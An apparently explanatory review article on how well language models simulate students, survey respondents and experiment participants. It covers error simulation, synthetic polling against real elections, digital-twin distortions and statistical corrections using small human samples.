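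Balog and Bakken also tried turning correct answers into wrong ones at random until the average matched. The correlation with difficulty was then close to zero, as expected. The simulation was about equally good when they dropped facts from the notes at random instead of keeping the most important ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from how much information the model lost. A child who misses a question may have remembered the wrong part of the story or misunderstood the part she remembered, whereas the model's notes were incomplete but accurate.

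### Training on wrong answers

Another approach is to train a model to make the errors, using invented examples. *PS²* (2026) trained a deliberately weak student model on generated solutions that contain either a misunderstood principle or a badly executed procedure. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) generated wrong answers together with the misconceptions that might have caused them, and used the consistency between the two to get good examples. Training on these examples made a model more accurate at giving the wrong answer that follows from a particular misconception. This is useful to somebody who already knows which misconception a pupil has, but invented examples can't show how many pupils have it.

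Do and colleagues trained two small models on example conversations in which the student corrected the answer after targeted feedback but otherwise defended it, kept it or became confused. Qwen3-4B's selective flip score rose by 0.56 on arithmetic and 0.25 on real multiple-choice questions, and much of the improvement carried over when they trained it on one set of questions and tested it on the other. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose by 0.45 and 0.09. A simulated student can therefore learn to hold on to a mistake. However, another language model wrote the example replies, following the researchers' idea of how a student should respond, so a high score doesn't show that real students respond that way.

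Training models on real students' words makes them behave more like students, but it doesn't remove the main fault. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) compared simulated students with real ones in conversations with a tutor. The trained models matched the real students' mix of correct, incorrect and other replies much better than models that were only prompted, which gave correct answers too often. But both kinds overestimated how often students are right, and the trained models rarely asked for information. Real wrong answers are also scarce, and collecting enough of them to train a simulator takes much of the work that the simulator was meant to save.

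Simulated errors are needed most for new questions, which no real people have answered yet. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and Mohammadi (2026) had experts examine 401 programming errors without knowing whether a student or a model had made them, and concluded that the two kinds were functionally indistinguishable. But the models differed in how closely their errors as a whole resembled the students'. On the problems that students struggled with most, the simulated errors became more varied and less like the students' errors.

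## Synthetic respondents compared with real surveys and experiments

A pollster may not care that a simulated bus driver knows the melting point of aluminium, as long as he votes as a real one would. Questions about votes, purchases and opinions have no correct answer that a model could reveal. Synthetic respondents have had some real successes on these subjects.

### The case for synthetic respondents

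Real respondents are hard to reach. Only about 0.5% to 2% of Americans will answer a pollster's calls and messages and complete an interview, according to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*.

In 2023, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 descriptions of thousands of people who had answered the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, and had it predict each person's vote. The predictions matched 90% of the real votes, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026). *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) gives correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 for the same study. However, the descriptions included each person's party, which is much of the information needed to predict a vote.

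Joon Sung Park and colleagues built digital twins in 2024 by interviewing more than 1,000 people for about two hours each and giving a model the transcripts. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, these twins had a relative accuracy of 85%. This doesn't mean that 85% of their answers were right. As Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) explain in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, the figure is a ratio:

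relative accuracy = accuracy of the twins / accuracy of the same people on a retest.

The denominator is there because people don't always give the same answer twice, so even a perfect copy of someone could not predict all their answers. Another set of twins, Twin-2K-500, had an accuracy of 72% and a relative accuracy of 88%, which implies that people reproduced their own earlier answers with an accuracy of about 82%.

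Models can also predict the results of experiments. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The experiments had 476 treatment effects, which are the differences that a message or other intervention makes to people's answers. GPT-4 simulated people in each condition, and the difference between the simulated groups was the predicted effect. These predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, matching or beating human forecasters. The later version in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, points out that GPT-4 could not have remembered all the results, because many of the studies were published after its training data ended.

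A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the predicted effects are the right size. If three messages change people's opinions by 1, 2 and 4 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is double the real effect. A researcher could use such a model to choose the best of 20 messages to test with real people, but a charity couldn't rely on it to estimate how many people its campaign would persuade.

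Training on past experiments may improve predictions further. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. The training brought the best model's predictions 36% closer to the distribution of people's answers in studies that were not in its training data.

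Companies have reported promising results too. In 2025, Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs compared synthetic shoppers with 9,300 human responses to 57 surveys about personal care products. The synthetic shoppers reached 90% of human test-retest reliability when ranking products, but *Synthetic respondents*, an online table of validation studies, describes their answers as too narrowly spread for absolute measurement. By that account, a company could use them to decide which of two toothpastes to develop, but not to estimate how many people would buy the one it chose. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* also reports a laptop study in which GPT-3.5's estimates of what people would pay for extra storage and memory were too low, at 64% to 90% of the human figures.

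### What 500 answers add to a digital twin

Peng, Olivier Toubia and their colleagues tested digital twins much more broadly. They recruited 1,784 members of the Twin-2K-500 panel, each of whom took part in at least one of 19 new preregistered studies. Panel members had already spent nearly two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and economic preferences. The new studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. GPT-4.1 then received each person's earlier answers and responded to the same new questions.

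Peng and colleagues scored each answer by its distance from the real person's:

accuracy = 1 − |human answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale.

On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The researchers also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers for each outcome, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too. They did the same for models that had less information.

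| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, without a model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only slightly higher than someone could score without knowing anything about the respondents. If people's answers were spread evenly over a scale from 1 to 7, answering 4 every time would score 0.71. Giving the model a person's 500 answers raised accuracy by only 0.014 compared with giving it no information about the person, and didn't raise it significantly compared with giving it only demographic facts.

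The same problem affects relative accuracy. Suppose people in these studies would have reproduced their own answers with an accuracy of 0.82, as in the earlier test. The twins' relative accuracy would then be 91%, but random answers would get 77%. Figures such as 85% and 88% are hard to interpret without knowing what random answers would have scored.

The extra information improved the correlation more than the accuracy. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model that has only their demographics might answer 3 for both, while one that has all their earlier answers might answer 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point on average, but only the second ranks the two people correctly. Still, a correlation of 0.197 means that the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people.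 Zhang and Ma's twins also had fairly good accuracy but weak correlations.

The twins predict poorly partly because people are hard to predict. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on real answers to each new question, using the same 500 earlier answers to describe each person. Even when it was trained on 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The model needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation and about 75 to match their accuracy, though the twins had seen no answers to the new question. The twins can therefore save a researcher some interviews, but their correlation is too low for predicting what a particular person thinks.

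Changing the model didn't help much. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and several others, but the highest correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with its randomness setting at zero.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues identify five ways in which the twins distort people: insufficient individuation, stereotyping, representation bias, ideological biases and hyper-rationality.

Insufficient individuation means that the twins were too similar to one another. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also too close to the model they were built on. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed on average by 0.252 from the real person's answer, but by only 0.175 from the answer of a model given no information about the person.

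The twins' answers were closer still, at 0.132, to those of twins given only demographic facts, which Peng and colleagues take as evidence of stereotyping. This comparison is a little unfair because all the simulated answers came from the same model, while people's answers contain random variation that no twin could predict. But it suggests that demographic facts such as age, education and party influenced the twins' answers more than one would hope, given how much else the model was told.

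The twins showed representation bias, meaning they were more accurate for some people than others. Accuracy was higher for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. The method would therefore work less well for a health agency studying misconceptions among people with little schooling.

The twins' ideological biases were fairly specific. Twins were more likely than the people they represented to think that others can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare. They also accepted hiring algorithms more readily and found targeted advertising less intrusive. A company that used twins to find out whether customers minded its algorithm might get a reassuring answer because of the model's bias.

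Hyper-rationality includes the hyper-accuracy that post-training may cause. In the two studies whose questions had correct answers, the twins tended to display perfect knowledge. They also failed to show the attraction effect, in which people choose an option more often when a similar but worse option appears beside it. Yet the twins' answers correlated with people's more strongly than average on questions about cognitive skills. Apparently the twins ranked people by ability with some success but scored nearly all of them too high.

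In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (2025), Ryan Liu and colleagues found the same tendency in choices between gambles. Both when simulating people and when predicting their choices, models gave answers closer to expected value theory than people's real choices were. That theory ranks options by multiplying each prize by its probability and adding the results. For example, a 50% chance of $100 has an expected value of $50, so it ranks higher under the theory than a certain $45, which many people would rather take. Liu and colleagues note that people also assume others are rational when interpreting their choices. A model that learned from what people write about one another could pick up the same assumption.

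### When the variety disappears

In *Synthetic replacements for human survey data?*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to answer as people with various demographic and political characteristics and rate their feelings towards social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in the real survey, but individual ratings varied less, and statistical analyses of how characteristics related to feelings gave different results.

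Too little variation can make a small effect look large. Researchers often divide the effect of a treatment by the standard deviation of the answers, which measures how widely they vary, to get a standardised effect *d*. A common rule of thumb for planning an experiment is

people needed in each group ≈ 16 / *d*².

Suppose a message raises support for a policy by 0.3 points on a 7-point scale, and the standard deviation is 1.5 among real people but 1.0 among synthetic respondents. The effect size *d* is then 0.2 for real people and 0.3 for synthetic respondents. A researcher who used the simulation to plan a real experiment would recruit about 180 people per group instead of the 400 she needs, and would quite likely miss the effect.

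Synthetic samples can miss unpopular answers entirely. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* identifies answer options chosen by more than 5% of people but fewer than 1% of synthetic respondents. A researcher using synthetic respondents to study an unusual remedy could conclude that nobody uses it.

Beliefs may also be correlated differently in a simulated population than in a real one. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 questions about attitudes. One of its measures is how much of the variation in all the answers a single underlying dimension can explain. If that share is high, you can predict a lot about a person's other answers from one of them. Suppose that 30% of people believe a myth about vaccines and 30% believe one about cancer.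 A simulation could get both percentages right without showing whether the two groups are the same people or barely overlap. An agency would need that information to decide whether to run one campaign or two.

### Opinion polls and elections

The polling tests are generally discouraging. Pew Research Center concluded in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (September 2026) that synthetic surveys using digital twins do a poor job of estimating public opinion. Errors were especially common for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The twins also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal, according to the report's chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*.

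Verasight has tested several models against its own surveys. Its first report, Morris's *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, found average errors from 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. For demographic subgroups, the average error was about 8 points. According to the extract in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), the best model also overstated disapproval of President Trump and almost never answered "don't know", while about 3% of people did.

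Those tests used questions that pollsters had asked many times, so the models' training data could have included reports of the answers. Predicting a future election avoids this problem. Five weeks before the US Senate elections of November 2026, Verasight finalized its predictions for 14 races. It drew 1,000 personas for each state from a detailed model of the population, which it had adjusted to match the 2024 election results and Pew's figures for party support. It then used GPT-6-sol to estimate the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate.

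| | Typical error in the margin | Average error towards Republicans | Winners called |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic respondents | 8.3 points | 5.7 points | 9 of 14 |
| Polling averages from the same day | 6.4 points | 3.8 points | 10 of 14 |

The typical error here is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which counts large misses more heavily than small ones. It combines a general lean towards one party with the errors that remain once that lean is removed:

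RMSE² = (average error)² + (spread of the errors)².

The spread of the errors is √(8.3² − 5.7²), or about 6.0 points, for the synthetic respondents and about 5.1 for the polls. The squared errors of the two methods differ by about 28, and nearly two-thirds of that difference (about 18) comes from the synthetic respondents' stronger lean towards Republicans. The polls did only slightly better, with one more correct winner in 14 races, and their own errors were large.

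Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in this result. Pew also polls real people. But Verasight committed to the predictions before the vote and compared them with the election results, which it could not influence. Its conclusion that synthetic respondents did somewhat worse than polls is also moderate enough to be believable. Verasight considers elections close to a best case for synthetic respondents, since Americans write about elections constantly and party loyalty predicts most votes.

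Pew's twins exaggerated the differences between demographic groups, while Verasight's personas got the direction of most differences right but made them too small. Suppose that 60% of older people and 40% of younger people support a policy. If a model gives every persona the most likely answer for their age, all of the older personas will support the policy and none of the younger ones will. A model that gives age too little weight might put support at 52% and 48%. Verasight asked for probabilities instead of a single answer from each persona, which would avoid the exaggeration. This may not fully explain the different results, because the questions and models also differed.

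### Consistent answers and arbitrary choices

Synthetic respondents can answer very consistently without resembling real people. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gave the same survey to 30 simulated people 20 times on each model. It calculated reliability by comparing the variation in scores between simulated people with the variation between repeats. A reliability of 1 means that each simulated person gives the same scores every time. The median across models was 0.87, and 23 of 31 models scored at least 0.78, a published figure for real people.

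A researcher who repeats a simulation and gets the same result learns that the model's result wasn't just chance in one run, but she still needs to compare it with people. The simulated savers answered €2,420 nearly every time, yet their answers were very little help in understanding how real people calculate interest.

A bigger simulated sample doesn't help much either. When Verasight increased the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000, the error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. With real people, the random error in an average shrinks as the sample grows:

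standard error = σ / √*n*,

where σ is the standard deviation and *n* the number of people. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, the average answer of the twins differed from that of the people by 0.352σ. Eight randomly chosen people would give an average with a standard error of about that size. Hundreds of twins were therefore roughly as informative about the average as eight to ten people. *Synthetic social data* (2025) reports an even less flattering comparison from a survey of values, in which a sample of two people was more accurate than the six models over 60% of the time.

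Results also depend on choices for which researchers have little guidance, such as which model to use, how to word the prompt and how much to say about each person. *The Threat of Analytic Flexibility in Using Large Language Models* compared 252 combinations of such choices on two psychological scales. Some ranked the participants well and others reproduced the spread of answers or the correlation between the scales, but combinations that did well on one of these measures tended to do badly on another. In a second study, 66 ways of repeating one of the original tests by Argyle and colleagues gave correlations with the human pattern ranging from 0.23 to 0.84. A researcher who tried several methods and reported the best could unintentionally make synthetic respondents look convincing.

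Bisbee and colleagues got different results from the same prompt over three months, presumably because the company had altered its model. Researchers who check synthetic respondents against people may therefore be using a different model a few months later.

### Which questions suit a simulation

Synthetic respondents match real surveys best on familiar questions. In Verasight's test of digital twins, the simulated results were within 2.1 points of the real ones for approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points for which party people would vote for in Congress, but up to 12.8 points off on newer questions. Giving a model more information doesn't reliably fix such errors. In *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Enns gave the model a further attitude and people's voting record, and used GPT-5 with written reasoning. Accuracy sometimes fell, and one estimate of attitudes to immigration was 11.3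 points off.

Familiarity with a study can also make a model show a human bias that it otherwise lacks. People tend to stay with the default option. For example, many more people are organ donors in countries where they have to opt out than in countries where they have to opt in. Peng and colleagues' twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but none in a new one, probably because they had learned from the literature how people respond in the classic one. A researcher who checked the twins only against famous studies would therefore be far too confident in them.

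One way round this is to test a model on answers that people give later. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) built personas for members of a Dutch household panel from their answers before 2023, then compared the personas' predictions with the same people's later answers. It recommends such personas mainly for designing surveys. For instance, a simulated respondent that misunderstands a question may help a researcher improve the wording before real people see it.

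Averages are also easier to predict than individual answers, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Hyper-accuracy limits this cancelling by pushing nearly all the errors in the same direction. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) therefore uses eleven tests to check overall percentages, group differences, relationships between traits, and responses to interventions separately. It finds that synthetic respondents can do well on one and fail badly on another.

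How well models simulate people also seems to depend on whether a question concerns values or facts. Models are trained on plenty of text from both sides of political arguments, and developers reward them for calculating compound interest correctly but not for settling on one correct vote. The evidence mostly fits this explanation. Models did well on votes, but their simulated savers knew far more than real savers, and even the best assistants predicted conspiracy beliefs very poorly. But the models in *Synthetic social data* failed on a survey of values, and the twins in Peng and colleagues' study had lower correlations with people on political questions than on others. Asking about values avoids the bias toward correct answers, but other biases remain.

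Confident errors combine several of these difficulties. They concern facts, researchers often want to know which individuals hold them, and some of the most interesting are too new or obscure for anyone to have published what percentage of people hold them.

### How a treatment effect disappears

Many researchers who study misconceptions want to correct them. If the simulated people never held the misconception, the correction has nobody to convince.

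Suppose that 40% of people hold a false belief and that reading a correction changes the minds of half of them. Belief falls from 40% to 20%, an effect of 20 points. Now suppose that only 3% of synthetic respondents hold the belief. The same correction can reduce belief by at most 3 points, and by only 1.5 points if it again persuades half the believers. With 200 people in each group, the real effect would be about four and a half times its standard error and easy to detect. The synthetic effect would be about as large as its standard error, so a researcher would probably report that the correction doesn't work.

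She could simulate 20,000 people instead, which costs little, and the effect would become statistically significant. It would still be 1.5 points.

The distortion can also reverse a comparison. Suppose she also tests a false article that convinces one in ten people who don't yet hold the belief.

| | Hold the belief at first | Effect of the correction | Effect of the false article |
|---|---|---|---|
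| Real people | 40% | −20 points | +6 points |
| Synthetic respondents | 3% | −1.5 points | +9.7 points |

The correction has by far the larger effect among real people, but the false article has the larger effect in the simulation because 97% of the synthetic respondents don't believe its claim at the start. Each text persuades the same share of the people it could persuade in both rows, so the reversal comes entirely from the number of initial believers.

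The correlation of 0.85 that Hewitt and colleagues found doesn't rule this out. A correlation would be unaffected if every effect shrank by the same proportion, but here the effects shrink or grow depending on how common the belief is. Experiments on opinions, where models start closer to people, could still produce a high overall correlation even if the predictions for corrections were poor. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* reports an experiment much closer to this problem, on how accurate people think a claim is. Hoq and Weninger gave models a prompt based on each human participant, had them rate accuracy from 0 to 10, and analysed both sets of answers in the same way. The models reproduced several effects in the right direction, but they differed in how large the effects were and in which kinds of people showed the largest effects.

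A researcher might try to adjust the simulated result by dividing the effect by the share of believers. In the example, dividing 1.5 percentage points by 3% gives the right persuasion rate, 50%. But with 200 synthetic respondents, that rate would be based on about six believers, and it would be accurate only if they reacted to the correction as real believers do.

She could also tell 40% of the personas that they hold the belief. She would need to survey real people to get that figure, and this approach may produce the opposite error. The simulated students that Do and colleagues tested gave up their mistakes after almost any feedback, relevant or not. If 95% of the simulated believers gave up the myth as easily, the correction would appear to reduce belief by 38 points instead of 20, and a useless correction might appear to work nearly as well.

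## What a model's answers can show about people

Suppose that 40% of a sample of people answer a question about a myth correctly, and that 40% of synthetic respondents do too. The matching percentages can't justify the assumptions needed to conclude that the model reasons about the myth as people do, that it will also match people on the next question, or that a test designed for people measures the same thing in a model.

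### From similar answers to similar minds

A match in error rates is evidence of a shared process only if it would be unlikely without one. Suppose that a model with a human-like process would come within five points of the human rate 90% of the time, and that a model that worked quite differently would do so 20% of the time by accident. A match is then 4.5 times as likely if the process is shared, which is moderate evidence. But if the researcher tries ten prompts and reports the best one, the chance of at least one accidental match rises to

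1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%,

assuming that the prompts succeed or fail independently. A match is now almost as likely with either kind of model, so it is hardly evidence at all. The same is true if somebody adjusts a simulator until its totals agree with people's.

In *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2024) uses the term "alignment as explanation" fallacy for the inference that a model whose answers match people's must produce them in the same way. Lin suggests looking at how performance changes with the task. For example, adding "let's think step by step" to the instructions improved models' scores on reasoning problems but not people's. Models also did as well as people on a test of keeping track of someone's mistaken belief, but did poorly after small changes to the story.

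Word associations, though still only behaviour, can show differences that survey answers don't. Zhang and Ma compared the words that people and three fairly small models produced in response to cues taken from theories of personality, stereotypes and morality. The models' words formed some of the same clusters as people's, but fewer than half of the words appeared in both the human and the model networks. People's associations were also better than the models' at predicting how pleasant or concrete other people would find a word. A model could therefore give a plausible survey answer about ageing while associating the word "ageing" with different things than people do.

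Researchers may learn more about people by experimenting on the models themselves. Lin describes a study that removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a model's training text. The model could still learn the construction from simpler phrases, such as "a few days". This shows that text contains enough information to learn the construction even when it has no examples of it. That is useful to researchers who study how children learn language, but it doesn't show that children learn the construction that way. Similarly, training a model on an invented myth could show that repetition alone is enough to produce a false answer, but not that repetition is why people believe myths.

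### From past agreement to a new question

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's, which seemed to make it a promising substitute for human participants. For *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues changed a few words in each of 30 of these scenarios to alter its meaning. In "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him", for example, they replaced "shame" with "shave". They had 374 people rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both versions to four models.

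| | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People's average rating of the man with the scissors rose from −2.9 to 0.5 once he was only giving a shave. GPT-4o-mini's rating barely changed, from −3.9 to −3.8. People's rating of somebody who found an expensive briefcase fell from 3.4 to −0.5 when that person looked for its key instead of its owner, while GPT-4o-mini's rose slightly, from 3.6 to 3.7. Even Centaur, a version of Llama trained on about 10 million human answers from 160 experiments, did no better than the original Llama.

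Schröder and colleagues argue that training prepares a model for text that resembles its training text, but not necessarily for text with a similar meaning. Their results fit this argument, but they also show that the original test was easy. Nearly all of the original scenarios described something plainly good or plainly bad. We can calculate from the published ratings that a program that rated every good action +4 and every bad one −4 would have had a correlation of 0.99 with people's ratings, as high as the best model's. The original correlations were therefore no evidence that the models could make the finer judgements required by the reworded scenarios.

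The four models are now old, and some of the new scenarios are very odd (one involves an elderly mosquito and an elevator). Llama and Centaur responded to the changes more than the GPT models did, so the weakness varies between models. Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that language models have had less trouble with negations and opposites as they have grown. A current model might do much better on these 30 scenarios, but this would need to be tested.

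A researcher who trusts a model on a new question because it matched people on old ones is assuming that the new question resembles the old ones in the ways that affect the match. Random selection can justify this assumption. If the researcher draws 50 questions at random from a list of 500 and the model matches people on those, it will probably match them on the other 450. But the sample doesn't justify trusting the model on a question outside the list, such as one about a myth that appeared last month. Questions that people have already answered also tend to be older and more widely discussed than the ones a researcher wants to ask.

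People's views also change after a model's training text ends, and telling the model the date doesn't seem to solve this problem. Zhang and Ma gave digital twins the dates of surveys conducted during the COVID-19 pandemic, along with news from the time. The models usually recognised both, but their predictions were hardly any more accurate. Companies also update their models. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, therefore advise researchers to evaluate a model separately for each task and to keep checking it while they use it.

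### Giving models tests designed for people

Exams can test understanding with only a few of the possible questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of somebody who thinks a haiku's three lines have five, eight and five syllables. All of this person's haikus will be wrong in the same way, so a teacher can find the mistake with one or two questions.

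To make this precise, they define an interpretation of a concept as a rule *f* that marks every possible example as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions *S* is a "keystone" if, for every *f* in *F*ₕ,

*f* = *f*\* on all of *S* implies *f* = *f*\* everywhere.

A person can answer all the questions in *S* correctly only if they understand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues show that the test is also valid for models when *F*ₗ, the set of interpretations that models might have, is the same as *F*ₕ. It would be enough for every misunderstanding that a model might have to be one that people might have too. A model with a misunderstanding outside *F*ₕ could pass the test without understanding the concept. They call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages.

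"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but often failed to apply them. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't. When models had defined a concept correctly, they still misclassified just over a quarter of the examples, where guessing would have got half wrong. They also failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met given conditions, and 40% of the time to edit one as required.

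No group of people did the same tasks, so we don't know how large the difference between people and models is. A student can also memorize the definition of the sunk cost fallacy and fail to spot an instance of it. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer this objection by counting a model as having passed only if it classifies several examples correctly. Performance on further examples was only modestly better under this requirement. Some models were also much more coherent than others. GPT-4o often misjudged its own examples when shown them again, while o3-mini rarely did. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

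The argument applies to tests of human error. In an anchoring test, people first consider an arbitrary number and then estimate a quantity, and their estimates tend to be too close to that number. Zhang and Ma gave digital twins an anchoring test about the number of countries in Africa. Twins based on one model, Qwen 2.5 Max, gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases. The test only works if the person has to guess, and a geographer who knew the answer would also ignore the anchor, so this result doesn't show that the model is immune to anchoring. Zhang and Ma suggest using invented facts to separate knowledge from bias.

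Even equal scores can mean different things. In a personality questionnaire, a question's loading measures how strongly the question is connected to the trait it is meant to measure. On one of the two questionnaires Zhang and Ma used, more than half of the loadings differed significantly between people and their twins. A person and a twin could therefore get the same openness score even though the questions relate to openness differently for each of them. The same might be true of a test of misconceptions. Someone who accepts 12 of 50 psychology myths may be fairly likely to accept other myths, but a researcher would need to check whether this is also true of a model that accepts 12.

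### The dispute over simulated participants

Schröder and colleagues advise psychologists not to use models as participants, but approve of using them for brainstorming and for refining an experiment. Lin also rejects replacing people with models but thinks models can usefully play roles. Lin describes six fallacies behind the idea of replacement. Three are about what a model is: that predicting words amounts to human intelligence, that fluent text comes from a mind, and that agreement with people explains how people think. The other three are about what its answers show: that a model's answers represent the average person's, that a label such as "Black woman" describes a uniform group, and that simulated answers can be the main evidence about people.

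*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) is more optimistic, provided researchers deal with the known faults. It defines a simulation as the use of a language model to generate accurate, verifiable data that researchers can use "as if it were behavioral data collected from human research subjects". Its position is about how such simulations could be developed, so the failures of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o-mini don't refute it.

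Supporters have good replies to some of the critics' more general arguments. Lin says that models lack the experience of living in the world and so can't truly replicate human intelligence. That may be true, but a model can predict something without having experienced it, as weather models do with rain. Schröder and colleagues cite a proof by van Rooij and colleagues that it is computationally infeasible to find, from observations alone, a model that responds like people to every possible input. But a pollster needs a model that responds like people to only perhaps twenty questions. The proof gives a reason to expect failures somewhere, but it doesn't show whether the model will fail on any of those twenty.

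The critics' practical argument is harder to answer. GPT-4 predicted the results of many experiments that it couldn't have read about, which is evidence that models can generalize to some new studies. But those were all survey experiments on Americans, and a researcher can't tell from a high correlation across many studies which predictions are wrong. She needs human data to find out, and Harding and colleagues, whom Schröder and colleagues cite, point out that she could then use that data instead of the predictions.

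Zhang and Ma take a position between the two. They think twins are most defensible for recovering broad patterns of meaning, a person's overall profile of answers and approximate relationships between traits, especially when the prompt includes information relevant to the trait. They think twins are least defensible for studying differences between people, changes over time, or the mistakes people make because their time and attention are limited. Most confident errors belong to this last group.

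All of these writers want researchers to check simulations against people. They disagree mainly about how far researchers can rely on a simulation for new questions after one successful check. If one check were enough for many new questions, simulation would save a lot of work. If every question needs its own check, simulation is worthwhile only when combining a small human sample with a large simulated one gives better results than using the human sample alone.

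### Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

Rothschild and colleagues recommend including at least some real people whenever a study uses synthetic respondents. One way to combine the two is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023. A researcher asks a fairly small random sample of people a question, and has the model answer it for each of them. She also has the model answer for a much larger number of people whom she hasn't asked. Then

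corrected estimate = mean of the many model answers + mean of (human answer − model answer) on the pairs.

Suppose that 90% of 10,000 synthetic respondents answer a question about a myth correctly. On 200 pairs, 40% of the people answer correctly, but 88% of their simulated counterparts do. The model is too accurate by 48 points, so

90% + (40% − 88%) = 42%.

The estimate is two points above the people's own 40% because the model did slightly better on the 10,000 descriptions than on the 200. This suggests that the 200 people were slightly less knowledgeable than the population, and the method adjusts for this difference.

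The uncertainty of the result depends mostly on the 200 pairs:

standard error² = variance of model answers / 10,000 + variance of (human − model) / 200.

If the model gave the correct answer for everybody, its answers wouldn't vary. The corrected estimate would be 100% + (40% − 100%), or 40%, and its standard error would be √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200), or 3.5 points. The researcher would have got the same estimate and standard error from the 200 people without the model.

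In the example, the model's answers do vary a little, and the result depends on whether they vary in the right way.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 200 people alone | 3.5 points |
| Correction, model always right | 3.5 points |
| Correction, model 88% right, errors unrelated to people's | 4.2 points |
| Correction, model 88% right, errors only for people who were wrong | 3.5 points |

If the model's errors are unrelated to which people were wrong, the correction makes the estimate less precise than the human sample alone. Even in the best case, where the model errs only for people who were wrong, the correction doesn't improve the estimate. The model errs for only 12% of the people, while 60% of them were wrong, so it can identify at most a fifth of those who erred.

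The researcher can do somewhat better by giving the model less weight:

corrected estimate = human mean + λ × (model mean on the 10,000 − model mean on the 200).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the model. With the best choice of λ and a very large simulated sample, *n* people are worth about

*n* / (1 − ρ²)

people, where ρ is the correlation between human and model answers. In the best case above, ρ is about 0.30, so the 200 people are worth about 220. At 0.197, the average correlation that Peng and colleagues found for digital twins, they would be worth about 208. Slides on the website of the National Academies report a gain of about 15% from adding 10,000 model answers to 100 human ones in work on people's diets, which would correspond to a correlation of about 0.36. To double the value of the human sample, the correlation would have to be about 0.71.

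The correction therefore removes the model's bias, but it can't provide information that the model doesn't have. It also works only if the 200 people are a random sample of the population and the researcher wrote the 10,000 descriptions in the same way as the 200. If people who believe the myth are less likely to take part, the corrected estimate will be wrong in the same direction as the estimate from the 200 people alone. The precision of an estimate for any group within the population depends on the number of pairs from that group. With only 20 people from villages, the standard error for villagers would be around 11 points, however many villagers the model simulated.

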